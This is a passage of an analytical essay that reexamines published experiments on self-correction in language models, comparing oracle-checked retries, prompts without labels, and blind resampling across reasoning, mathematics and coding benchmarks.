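These calculations help interpret an experiment by Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*. In their method, Thought-ICS, the model writes its reasoning in separate steps. When a checker rejects the final answer, the model names the first step it thinks is wrong. The system deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from what is left. With an oracle as the checker, Samanta and colleagues report gains of 20 to 40% over ordinary step-by-step reasoning across eight models and six benchmarks.

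LLaMA-3B, the smallest of the models, improves from 20% to 63% on GPQA, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, but only from 7% to 12% on AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Those starting scores come from ordinary reasoning. Recovery rates should be calculated from the model's first attempts in the format that Thought-ICS uses, which scored 22% on GPQA and 5% on AIME.

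The guessing rates below depend heavily on the number of rounds allowed. Samanta and colleagues set a limit of ten for two of the methods they compare. For Thought-ICS, LLaMA-3B averaged 8.9 rounds on the problems it retried more than once, so that method's limit must have been at least nine. The rates assume nine rounds.

| | GPQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 4 | 1,000 |
| First attempt in the Thought-ICS format (%) | 22 | 5 |
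| Score with oracle verification (%) | 63 | 12 |
| Errors rescued | 53% | 7% |
| Errors rescued by guessing with elimination | 100% | 0.9% |
| Errors rescued by guessing with repeats allowed | 92% | 0.9% |

Eliminating rejected answers would take GPQA accuracy to 48% after one retry, 74% after two and 100% after three. That standard is slightly unfair to Thought-ICS, because the prompt for a new attempt contains only the question and the steps the system kept. The model isn't shown which answer the oracle rejected, so it can't rule it out. The row that allows repeats describes a guesser with the same limitation, which picks one of the four options at random each time. Even this guesser's accuracy would exceed 63% after three retries.

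So the 41-point rise on GPQA gives no evidence that LLaMA-3B corrected its reasoning. It may have done so on some questions, but guessing letters at random would have produced a larger rise. The model probably did worse than random guessing because the steps it kept often led back to the same wrong option. The loop also ends early if the model can't find a faulty step.

The seven-point rise on AIME is more interesting, because guessing would have solved about one of the 95 problems that the model first got wrong, and the model solved seven. It must have used some mathematics, but it's less clear whether it used its own diagnosis of the error. Repeated fresh attempts could also explain the small gain. If the model had a 10% chance of solving each of just ten of those 95 problems on a fresh attempt, nine fresh attempts at each would be expected to solve about six of them.

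Three of the six benchmarks are multiple-choice, so average gains across all six combine both situations. They also include gains unrelated to correction. For the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, average accuracy was about 55% with ordinary reasoning, 72% on the first attempt in the new format, and 82.5% after retries with the oracle, so more than half of the improvement came before the oracle rejected any answers.

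Samanta and colleagues have better evidence that locating the error helps. Three stronger models marked where each solution first went wrong, and new attempts succeeded about 5 percentage points more often overall when the kept steps contained no error. Some of this difference could come from easier problems, where a model may be better both at finding its mistakes and at solving the problem the second time. The researchers leave open whether the method is genuine self-correction or a structured form of resampling.

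Their comparison with majority voting doesn't answer that question, because majority voting takes the most common of ten answers without checking any of them, while Thought-ICS in the oracle setting has every attempt checked against the answer key. That check makes a large difference even with random guessing. If a model guesses ten times on a four-option question, its most common guess is right 25% of the time, while an oracle that stops at the first right guess succeeds 94% of the time.

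## Rerunning the experiment without the answer key

The most direct way to find out what an answer key contributes is to rerun the experiment without it. Huang and colleagues did this in a 2024 paper at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Much of the later work on self-correction either builds on their result or tries to overturn it.

### Scores with and without labels

The rerun used three benchmarks on which RCI or Reflexion had reported large gains. GPT-3.5 answered 1,319 questions from GSM8K and 1,221 from CommonSenseQA, while GPT-4 answered a random 200 from each. On HotpotQA, both models answered the 100 questions from the Reflexion paper, but from memory, without searching Wikipedia. The prompts came mostly from the original papers and followed the same three steps of answering, reviewing and answering again.

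The runs with labels used oracle stopping and had at most two rounds. In the runs without labels, the model reviewed every answer in both rounds and had to repeat an answer to keep it.

| Model and benchmark | First answer (%) | With labels (%) | Without labels, one round (%) | Without labels, two rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
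| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

Accuracy rose in all six cases with labels and in none without them.

Comparing the two sets of runs also shows how often a model found the right answer and then lost it. The model sees the same prompts in both until it first gives a right answer, so the score with labels is a good estimate of how often it gives the right answer at some point in the run without labels. For GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, that is about 90% of the questions, yet it finished with the right answer on only 42%, so it gave up a right answer on nearly half. Random guessing with the same stopping rule would also have come close to 90%. On GSM8K, the same comparison gives a loss of about 10%.

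GPT-3.5 ended with its original answer on 74.7% of the GSM8K questions and a different answer on the other 334 or so. It finished with about 16 fewer right answers. Some of the changes replaced one wrong answer with another, so at most about 159 answers went from wrong to right and at most about 175 went from right to wrong. On CommonSenseQA, at least 415 of its roughly 925 right answers became wrong.

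One answer that changed from wrong to right was for a problem about party bags. Christina needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests will not turn up. She invites 16 friends, and each bag costs $2. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the four absent guests and then also multiplied by 0.75, which gave a total cost of $18. In its review, it identified the double counting of absences and changed the answer to $24, which is correct.

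In another problem, the review made a correct answer wrong. Terry eats two yogurts a day, and a pack of four costs $5. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated a cost of $2.50 a day, or $75 over 30 days. In its review, it halved the number of days because a pack lasts two days, which gave $37.50, but the daily price already accounted for this. This is the same kind of double adjustment that it had removed from the other answer. Both reviews begin with a statement that there was a mistake, and a reader who could not do the sums could not tell which one to trust.

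### A prompt that was no longer true

Huang and colleagues concluded that language models cannot properly judge whether their own reasoning is correct. But taking away the labels removed the stopping rule and also meant that the review prompt, "find problems with your answer", was sent after right answers as well as wrong ones, so its implication that the answer had problems was no longer always true. On GSM8K, 76% of GPT-3.5's first answers and more than 95% of GPT-4's were right. The runs without labels don't belong in any of the four cells of the two-by-two design, because the message that follows a right answer is neither neutral nor truthful.

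In a third published example, GPT-3.5 correctly counts 260 sheep in three cities. When the prompt asks it to find problems with its answer, it apologises for "the mistake in my previous response", repeats the calculation, and gets 260 again. But when a question has five plausible options, a model looking for a mistake can easily find a reason to switch. In one CommonSenseQA example about the result of a thrust with a sharp sword, GPT-3.5 changes its answer from "puncture wound" to "competition" because fencers normally use blunt swords.

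The fall in accuracy is still good evidence about RCI as a procedure. Anyone without an answer key has to send the same prompt after right and wrong answers, and some right answers will be changed to wrong ones as a result. The fall is weaker evidence about what the models can do, since they might have judged their answers better if nobody had implied that those answers were wrong.

Huang and colleagues were aware of this and tried three more neutral wordings on two other models, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, with 200 questions per benchmark. The wording made little difference to Llama-2 after two rounds. Its accuracy fell from 62.0% to at most 41.5% on GSM8K and from 64.0% to at most 43.0% on CommonSenseQA. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell much less. When prompted to verify its answer and explain, it went from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K and from 84.0% to 83.5% on CommonSenseQA.

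### What 200 questions can show

Half a point on 200 questions is one question. Only answers that change between right and wrong affect the difference in score. Suppose ten answers change, and each is equally likely to go either way. The difference between gains and losses then has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2 questions, which is 1.6 points. Chance will often produce a change of two points in either direction and will sometimes produce three. A one-question loss is therefore compatible with a prompt that does modest harm, modest good, or nothing.

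If 5% of answers change in this way, a one-point difference needs about 1,900 questions to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but GSM8K's whole test set has only 1,319.

GPT-4's larger fall on GSM8K, from 191 right answers to 178, is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if GPT-4 corrected all nine of its errors, it would have lost 22 right answers, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 9 comes up by chance only about 3% of the time. So the experiment establishes that asking GPT-4 to find problems made it worse at grade-school mathematics, but it can't establish that a neutral request to check does the same to GPT-4-Turbo.

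### The case for intrinsic self-correction

The fullest defence of intrinsic self-correction starts from this weakness. In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) argue that self-correction works without labels if the prompts are fair and the temperature is zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each next word, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. They reason that a model's judgement of its own answer is something like a yes or a no, and that random sampling sometimes flips it. When most answers are right to begin with, these flips make more answers wrong than right.

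They compared three sets of prompts on six benchmarks, without using labels during self-correction. One set used the "find problems" wording, and another asked the model to check whether its answer was correct or incorrect. The third avoided both words and asked the model to verify whether its response "provides the most appropriate answer to the question". For GPT-4, they used the same version of GPT-4-Turbo as Huang and colleagues, also at temperature zero, so the results fit into one table.

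| Wording of the review prompt | Experiment | GSM8K (%) | CommonSenseQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find problems | Liu and colleagues | 94.5 → 89.5 | 84.1 → 73.6 |
| Correct or incorrect? | Liu and colleagues | 94.5 → 92.0 | 84.1 → 82.8 |
| Most appropriate answer? | Liu and colleagues | 94.5 → 95.0 | 84.1 → 84.6 |
| Assume it could be either, report serious problems | Huang and colleagues | 91.5 → 90.0 | 84.0 → 83.0 |
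| Determine whether correct; if wrong, find the problems | Huang and colleagues | 91.5 → 90.0 | 84.0 → 81.0 |
| Verify and explain | Huang and colleagues | 91.5 → 91.0 | 84.0 → 83.5 |

Presupposing that an answer contains problems clearly affects the result. The "find problems" prompt lowered this model's accuracy on CommonSenseQA by about ten points, while no other wording had lowered it more than three by the end. Despite their opposite titles, the two papers hardly disagree on the question in dispute. Both ran GPT-4-Turbo on 200 GSM8K questions, and with the gentlest wording, the number of correct answers fell by one in one paper and rose by one in the other.

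Wording doesn't fully explain GPT-3.5's collapse on CommonSenseQA, either. With "find problems", Liu and colleagues saw its accuracy fall from 75.9% to 66.3%, still far above the 38.1% in the original experiment. They used a later version of the model and a temperature of 0 rather than Huang and colleagues' 1, and either change could explain the difference. But temperature can't explain every collapse, because Llama-2 collapsed at temperature 0.

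With the fair prompts, average accuracy rose by between 0.6 and 1.1 points on all four models. Liu and colleagues report that these gains are statistically significant, which is plausible because a fair prompt changes few answers, so even a small surplus of good changes can be significant. But the gains are very unevenly spread. GPT-3.5's 1.1-point gain comes to about 38 questions out of 3,500, and 27 of those are from HotpotQA and a set of questions about sport, which together contain only about 300 questions. GPT-3.5's first answers on HotpotQA scored 31%, well below the 47% scored by Mistral's small 7B model, although GPT-3.5 did better than that model on every other benchmark. Something other than a lack of knowledge, such as the format of the answers, probably lowered GPT-3.5's first score, and the retry may have fixed that.

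A follow-up on three sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model has the same problem. Liu and colleagues tentatively conclude that larger models are better at correcting themselves, since the gains on GSM8K grow with size. But the scores after correction were similar, at 85.5%, 88.9% and 88.6% for the small, medium and large models. The scores before correction varied much more, from 85.2% for the smallest model to 74.5% for the largest. It would be strange for the largest model to be the worst at grade-school arithmetic, so here too the first answers seem to have had a problem that a second request fixed. Even the "find problems" prompt raised the largest model's score by nearly 12 points.

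### When the first prompt is too weak

A poor first prompt can make any second prompt look like self-correction. Huang and colleagues found a clear case in Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a model writes feedback on its own output. In one test, the model must write text that uses all of 20 to 30 given words. The reported share of words included rose from 44% to 67% with self-correction. But the first prompt did not clearly state this requirement, while the feedback prompt asked which words were missing. When Huang and colleagues added the requirement to the first prompt, the model included 81.8% of the words on its first try, and self-correction then lowered this to 75.1%.

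The defenders' own data contain a milder example. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 scored 75.35% when it answered without explaining its reasoning. It scored 75.92% both after a self-correction step that had it reason first and then judge the answer, and when it was asked for an explanation from the start. Liu and colleagues take this as support for their view that self-correction works much like asking a model to reason step by step. That view is reasonable, but it makes self-correction a roundabout way of asking for reasoning. An easy control is to take any instruction that appears only in the retry prompt and also try it in a first prompt, to see whether the model needed its earlier answer.

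### Who decides what gets a retry

Later experiments differ in who or what decides which answers get another attempt, and their results are hard to compare until we know this.

*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) used automatic judges to decide which answers would be retried. Models had to write trick questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test whose questions have a tempting wrong answer, without copying existing test items. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, the tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Three language models judged each question, and it failed if any of them rejected it. Only failed questions were retried, and those that had passed counted as successes at the end. A task like this has no answer key, but the judges had the same effect as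 one because a retry could not turn a success into a failure.

Across eight models, the pass rate rose from 23.0% to 44.1%. If every retry had the same chance of success as a first attempt at the same task, the rate would have reached about 40%, so most of the gain can be explained without reflection. The results differed between the two versions of the task. When the models had to invent questions, they reached 28.1%, slightly below the 31% expected on that assumption. When they had to find and adapt existing trick questions, they reached 60.2%, compared with an expected rate of about 49%. Learning that a particular riddle is unacceptable may help more when the task is to find another one.

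The researchers also included a bare retry, in which the model just replaced its failed questions. This worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written reflection, and only the third, a written explanation of the failure, did better. When a retry failed, it failed in the same way as before 85% of the time, compared with the 75% expected if failures were drawn at random from the same mix. Weatherhead and colleagues reasonably infer that the models mostly benefited from another attempt rather than from repairing faults. Their finding that reasoning models gained less than the others is less well supported. They report gains of 3.6 points for reasoning models and 11.1 for the others in the text, but the scores they list for each model give a gain of about 21.6 points for both groups.

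Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, let the model decide when to stop. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini answered multiple-choice questions and then checked their answers "for factual errors or logical flaws". The model could accept its answer, which ended the loop, or give a new one, up to ten times. The loop didn't use the correct answers, and the prompt favored neither option.

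| Benchmark | GPT-4o (%) | GPT-4o-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exams) | 87.8 → 88.8 | 74.8 → 76.0 |
| HeadQA (Spanish specialist exams) | 91.4 → 90.6 | 79.1 → 79.1 |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 70.8 → 69.0 | 71.6 → 69.6 |

None of these changes is large. The HeadQA loss is two questions out of 244. The MedQA percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of questions out of the test's 1,273, but they would fit a sample of 500, in which case the gains would be five and six questions.

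With a neutral prompt, GPT-4o accepted its first answer on more than 85% of the questions in every benchmark. This preserved most of its right answers, but it also left many wrong ones in place. On PubMedQA, 29% of its first answers were wrong, so it must have accepted at least about half of those errors.

Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer and often go back over their work unprompted, so researchers can test self-correction without a retry message. For *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 chains from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. Another model marked every place where a chain reached a possible answer, and human checkers agreed with 94% of a sample of these marks. The researchers used the answer key only afterwards, to score the answers.

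More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the preceding answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. These percentages make reflection look slightly worse than it is, because a right answer should be confirmed, and a chain with one correction followed by five double-checks counts as only one correction in six reflections. Accuracy is a fairer measure. Final answers were between 1.4 and 3.5 points more accurate than the first answers in the same chains, while everything after the first answer took up between 17% and 48% of the text. So these models did correct themselves without a key and without anyone implying that they were wrong, but the improvement was small and took a considerable amount of extra text.

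Kang and colleagues also found that training on chains with more reflection made models more accurate, with a gap of about 4 points between the least and the most reflective training sets. Nearly all of that improvement was in the first answer, and only 0.3 points came from better corrections.

### One method with and without an oracle

Most papers report results either with an oracle or without one. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports both for the same systems. One model was trained as a critic to judge solutions and comment on them, while another solved the problems and revised its solutions. Training used correct answers, but in the main tests the critic had to judge what to revise without them.

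With the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 as both solver and critic, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 58.4% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 75.7% to 87.7% on GSM8K. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, it rose only from 63.4% to 65.7%. The first stage of training had rewarded the critic only for correctly judging whether a solution was right.

How often a critic judges solutions correctly helps explain the differences. On AQuA, a critic that approved every solution would be right 63.4% of the time, because the solver is right that often. A critic trained only to imitate example critiques was right 68.7% of the time, only slightly above that baseline, and its advice lowered the solver's accuracy by 3.9 points. The fully trained critic was right 78.1% of the time and raised accuracy by 2.4 points.

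When Xi and colleagues used an oracle as the judge, every method they compared did better, including those with critics that judged badly. An experiment that always uses an oracle would miss those critics' main weakness. The fully trained critic still performed best, which suggests that its comments, as well as its verdicts, were more useful.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, by Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), tests self-correction more broadly. Their benchmark, CorrectBench, covers common-sense questions, mathematics and programming, and they conclude that self-correction can improve accuracy, especially on complex reasoning. That conclusion covers methods with external feedback and specially trained models as well as intrinsic self-correction, so it doesn't show how much a model gains with no outside information. Consistent with the results above, models that already reason well gained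 little from further correction, and simply asking for step-by-step reasoning was competitive with the correction methods while using less computation.

### Answers that a model can check

The best recent evidence for intrinsic self-correction comes from problems whose answers are easy to check. If self-correction fails because models can't judge their own answers, it should work on problems like these. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models at temperature zero, without using the answer key during correction. They chose their tasks partly in response to a 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues, which, by their account, argues that the literature overstates self-correction through impractical set-ups and unfair comparisons.

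One of their tasks is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. The model gets a list of conditions such as "x1 is true or x5 is false" and has to set every variable to true or false so that all the conditions hold. Finding such a setting can be very hard, but checking one is easy. All five models improved on the 234 problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 75.6% to 93.6%, Mistral Large from 34.6% to 65.0%, and a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google withdrew during the study, from 97% to 100%. Hardly any right answers turned wrong, with the highest rate being Mistral Large's, at 2.1% of the problems.

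Here the models could reliably judge their own answers, so they did not need the answer key. It is less clear whether they needed a second attempt. The first prompt asked for a setting that satisfies all the conditions, while the retry prompt also told the model to check them one by one. Adding that instruction to the first prompt might have produced some of the same gain.

This problem is more serious for BBEH, a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. The first prompt for its open-ended questions told the model to act as "a precise short-answer engine", and only the retry prompt gave it permission to think step by step. DeepSeek V3.1's score on these questions rose from 35.3% to 47.0%. Across BBEH, the largest average gain was 16 points, on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, while scores on film recommendations fell by 4 points. Stav and colleagues found larger gains on tasks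 that required more reasoning or had answers that were easier to verify. We would also expect larger gains on tasks that required more reasoning if the models were simply benefiting from permission to reason.

The prompts for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, avoid this problem because they ask for step-by-step reasoning from the start. On 200 multiple-choice questions, all five models improved by between 1 and 7 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which replaced the withdrawn preview, gained the least. The gains did not come from the models identifying which of their answers were right. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 11.0% to 13.5% while keeping fewer than a quarter of its initially right answers, and DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 13.5% to 20.0% while keeping 37%.

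The accounting identity explains how this is possible. A model that is right 11% of the time has eight wrong answers for every right one, so it can change most of its right answers to wrong ones and still raise its score by correcting one error in eight. With oracle stopping, Haiku would have kept its right answers, so the same retries would have raised its score by 11 points instead of 2.5.

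## Comparing retries with fresh attempts under the same checker

Removing the answer key shows what a model can do by itself, but not whether the retry message helped while the key was in use. To test the message, an experimenter can keep the checker and give the model only the original question each time, which is blind resampling with oracle stopping. If a retry loop with the same checker and the same number of attempts scores higher, the extra points come from what the model was shown or told.

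### Why single answers and majority votes are poor controls

A model in a retry loop gets extra attempts, a checker that picks out a right one, and a message. A model that answers once gets none of these, so attributing the whole difference between their results to the message wrongly includes the effects of the extra attempts and the checker.

Samanta and colleagues used majority voting as a comparison, which gives the model the same number of attempts but doesn't use the checker. A retry loop can therefore beat majority voting even if the retry message is useless.

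Voting over independent answers is a fair control for loops that have no checker. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares the two on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems. Voting did better than answering repeatedly in sequence for all three models tested.

Two methods given the same number of attempts can still differ in cost, because a prompt that includes earlier answers is longer. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, 2026) shows how to account for this difference. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p* and costs *c*, the best method to repeat on a large fixed budget is the one with the highest value of −ln(1 − *p*)/*c*. A fresh attempt that succeeds 20% of the time for one cent scores 0.22, while an informed retry that succeeds 30% of the time for two cents scores 0.18.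 Fresh attempts are better in this case because two of them also cost two cents, and at least one succeeds 36% of the time.

### Taking GPT-4's retry loop apart

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, studied a retry loop by removing its parts one at a time. They tested GPT-4 on four sets of 100 problems. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, it must find a sequence of actions that rearranges blocks. In Mystery Blocksworld, the same kind of problem is disguised with unrelated words.

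A program can check any proposed solution to these problems without a stored answer. The problems also have many possible answers, so ruling out a few wrong ones doesn't make them easy the way it would a multiple-choice question. Stechly and colleagues chose the tasks partly for this reason.

In the retry conditions, GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds, and each new prompt included all its earlier answers and the feedback on them. The feedback either said only that the answer was wrong or also named the first error. In the fresh-sample conditions, GPT-4 got only the original prompt each time. The table gives the number of problems solved.

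| Problems | Single answer | "Wrong" only | First error named | 15 fresh samples | 25 fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 |
| Total of 400 | 65 | 144 | 170 | 145 | 172 |

Retrying after "wrong" solves more than twice as many problems as giving a single answer, but about as many overall as drawing 15 fresh samples under the same checker. Majority voting over 15 answers solved 66 problems, about the same as a single answer, so an experimenter who used it as the control would have credited the "wrong" verdict with nearly 80 extra solutions.

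The fresh samples also required less text. When each prompt repeats the whole history, the total text grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. Fresh samples avoid this growth, so Stechly and colleagues could try 25 of them as well. They made a similar comparison with Tree of Thoughts, a more elaborate method that searches through partial solutions. It had reportedly solved 74% of the same Game of 24 problems, while GPT-4 solved 70% with 150 plain attempts and a checker.

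With only 100 problems per task, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 5 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of up to 7. The bare verdict's 8-point lead over fresh samples in the Game of 24 could easily be chance, and so could its 8-point deficit in Blocksworld. Even over all 400 problems, the uncertainty is about 6 points either way. The experiment rules out a large benefit from the bare verdict on these tasks, but the results are equally consistent with a small benefit or a small harm.

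Blocksworld is the exception to the general pattern. GPT-4 solved 87 problems there when the checker named the first error, compared with 68 for 15 fresh samples, a 19-point gap of more than three standard errors. The checker reports the first action that can't be carried out and the condition it lacks, which shows how much of the plan works. The same kind of report didn't help in Mystery Blocksworld, where actions have names like "succumb", so GPT-4 apparently needed familiar terms to use the diagnosis. Listing every error did no better than naming only the first, with 83 Blocksworld problems solved.

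One published transcript shows how a verdict can lead a model away from a right answer. GPT-4 had to make 24 from 1, 1, 4 and 6. Its third answer included (6 / (1 / 4)) * 1, which is correct. The checker rejected it as malformed, probably because GPT-4 had written a sentence in front of it. GPT-4 then dropped one of the 1s, which made the expression wrong, and later tried others that equaled 15, 18 and 17. If GPT-4 had instead been resampled without seeing the verdict, the checker would have made the same mistake, but the next prompt would not have discouraged GPT-4 from giving the same expression again.

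### Showing a model its failed program

Code is well suited to repeating this comparison because tests can check programs automatically. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, compared four kinds of retry on MBPP+, a set of 378 short Python tasks, using Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model attempted every task once, then retried each failed task up to eight times. Retries ended at the first program that passed.

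The four conditions differed only in what followed the original instruction:

- In blind resampling, nothing followed it.
- In the placebo condition, the model saw its failed program and a notice that the program was incorrect.
- In the feedback condition, it saw the failed program and the test output, which gave the failing input, the expected value and the value the program returned.
- In the reflection condition, it saw the same material and had to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting the program.

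The table gives the percentage of all tasks solved.

| Model size | First attempt | Blind resampling | Failure notice | Test output | Test output and reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7B | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

Showing the model the failed program with a bare notice lowered its score by 6.1 points at 1.5B and 6.9 points at 3B, compared with blind resampling. Both differences are statistically significant. At 7B, the gap was about 2 points and could be due to chance.

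Adding real test output to the notice changed scores by 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points, none of them significant differences. This is surprising, because the output included the correct result for a failing input, and that input came from the same tests that decided the score. The leak should have favoured the feedback condition, which still scored lower than blind resampling at the two smaller sizes.

A paper that compared the 1.5B model's feedback score only with its first attempt would report a gain of 12.2 points, but blind resampling gained 18.3. The model fixed 28% of its failures when given the test output and 42% with blind resampling.

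Reflection did best of the three conditions that showed the failed program. At 7B it finished 0.8 points ahead of blind resampling, a difference well within chance, and used about 2.5 times as many output tokens. At 1.5B it used 5.5 times as many tokens as blind resampling. In every condition, the first two retries produced about half of the total gain, so long loops were mostly a poor use of computing time.

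### Anchoring on the failed attempt

The earlier calculation of a verdict's value assumed that a model drops an answer once told it is wrong. Verma found that these models often repeat the answer with little change. When the prompt contained the failed program, between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling. Verma calls this anchoring, because the model stays close to its starting point and makes small edits when it needs a different approach.

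Repeating a failed program uses up an attempt. If a fresh attempt at a task succeeds 10% of the time, eight independent attempts succeed at least once in 57% of cases. If half of the eight only reproduce an earlier failure, the model effectively has four attempts, and its chance falls to 34%. The real loss is probably smaller, since a nearly identical program can contain the one-character change that fixes the bug.

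The reflection results partly support this explanation. Of the three conditions that showed the failed program, reflection produced the least similar retries, and at 3B and 7B it also had the highest score. But at 1.5B reflection made retries less similar without solving any more tasks.

Verma also tested whether longer prompts simply distract small models. Before the first attempt, the models saw two of their own successful programs for other tasks, chosen either at random or for relevance. This had no significant effect at any model size. So adding just any code to the prompt doesn't cause the harm, and Verma concludes that the model's own failed attempt does.

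That conclusion goes a little too far. The added examples were correct programs for different tasks, while the harmful program was a wrong one for the same task. Another model's wrong program for the same task might do just as much damage, but the experiment didn't test this. It also didn't test telling the model that it had failed without showing it its program, so we can't tell how much of the 6.1 points came from the program and how much from the notice of failure.

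### Replications and limits

The main runs used compressed versions of the models, which might handle long prompts badly. The results were almost the same with the uncompressed 1.5B model, where the failure notice lowered performance by 7.9 points. Verma repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder, a model family from another laboratory, and again found a significant drop at both sizes tested.

Across these six configurations, the loss is smaller for models with better first attempts, with a correlation of 0.96. Verma's explanation is that a strong model's failed program is a better starting point. But a model with fewer failures also has fewer tasks on which a bad retry can hurt its score. The last column below corrects for this by dividing the loss by the share of tasks the model failed at first.

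| Model | First attempt (%) | Loss from failure notice (points) | Loss as a share of failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 20.1 | 13.8 | 17% |
| Qwen 1.5B, uncompressed | 56.1 | 7.9 | 18% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 56.6 | 6.1 | 14% |
| Qwen 3B | 59.8 | 6.9 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.8 | 4.5 | 11% |
| Qwen 7B | 70.9 | 1.9 | 7% |

Most of the apparent trend among the weaker models disappears when the loss is measured as a share of each model's failures. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B lost twice as many points as Qwen 3B, but the same share of its failures. The loss still seems smaller for the two largest models, but they had only 110 to 150 failed tasks each, so the difference could partly be noise.

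Verma registered the hypotheses before running the experiments and has published the code and records. But the study has one author and tests only small models on short functions from one family of benchmarks, so its results may not hold for large models working on long tasks.

A robotics experiment suggests that seeing the failed program can hurt a 7B model's results too. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write programs for a simulated robot arm and gave it five retries on 252 failures. Fresh attempts fixed 68.3% of them. When the model got short written advice and wrote a new program without seeing the old one, it fixed 85.3%. When it got the advice along with its failed program and had to edit that program, it fixed only 21.4%. The instruction also changed from writing to editing, so the failed program may not explain the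 whole drop.

The advice worked just as well when it concerned a different failure, which suggests that it served as general guidance on the task. In earlier runs, Aphale and Singh had also replaced the advice with generic text of the same length, again without the failed program, and this did 29.8 points worse than fresh attempts. The prompt in those runs referred to a repair plan that didn't exist, which may have confused the model, but the result shows that a retry message can do harm even without a failed program for the model to anchor on. With a 32B model, fresh attempts and advice fixed the same 52 of 55 failures, so there was almost nothing left for the advice to improve.

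### Self-repair with GPT-4

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) had already compared repair with fresh sampling on larger models. A model wrote several programs for each task. For each program that failed its tests, the model received the error message, explained the fault and wrote a repair. In the control, the model wrote the same total number of programs from scratch, and these were checked with the same tests.

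For GPT-4 on APPS, a collection of programming problems, the benefit of repair depended on how attempts were split between first programs and repairs. Ten first programs with one repair each had a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. With two first programs and ten repairs each, the pass rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh programs. This fits with anchoring, since ten repairs of the same program can all keep its mistaken approach. GPT-3.5 gained very little from repair on APPS, even with the best settings.

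GPT-4's poor explanations seem to have been a large part of the problem. Olausson and colleagues recruited 16 programmers to explain the faults in 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 33.3% of the time with its own explanations and 52.6% of the time with the programmers'. The researchers also read 80 explanations of each kind and found that 32 of GPT-4's were clearly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the programmers'.

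Sequential retries may also be more useful when a very large number of attempts is allowed. *ReAPO* (2026) compares independent answers on AIME 2025 with pairs of attempts in which the second follows a failed first one. With a few attempts, independent answers from the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base did slightly better. But the pairs needed about 1.7 times fewer answers to match the success rate of 2,048 independent ones. After that many attempts, fresh answers to the remaining problems are probably repeating the same few mistakes, so knowing about a failure helps more.

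### Large coding agents

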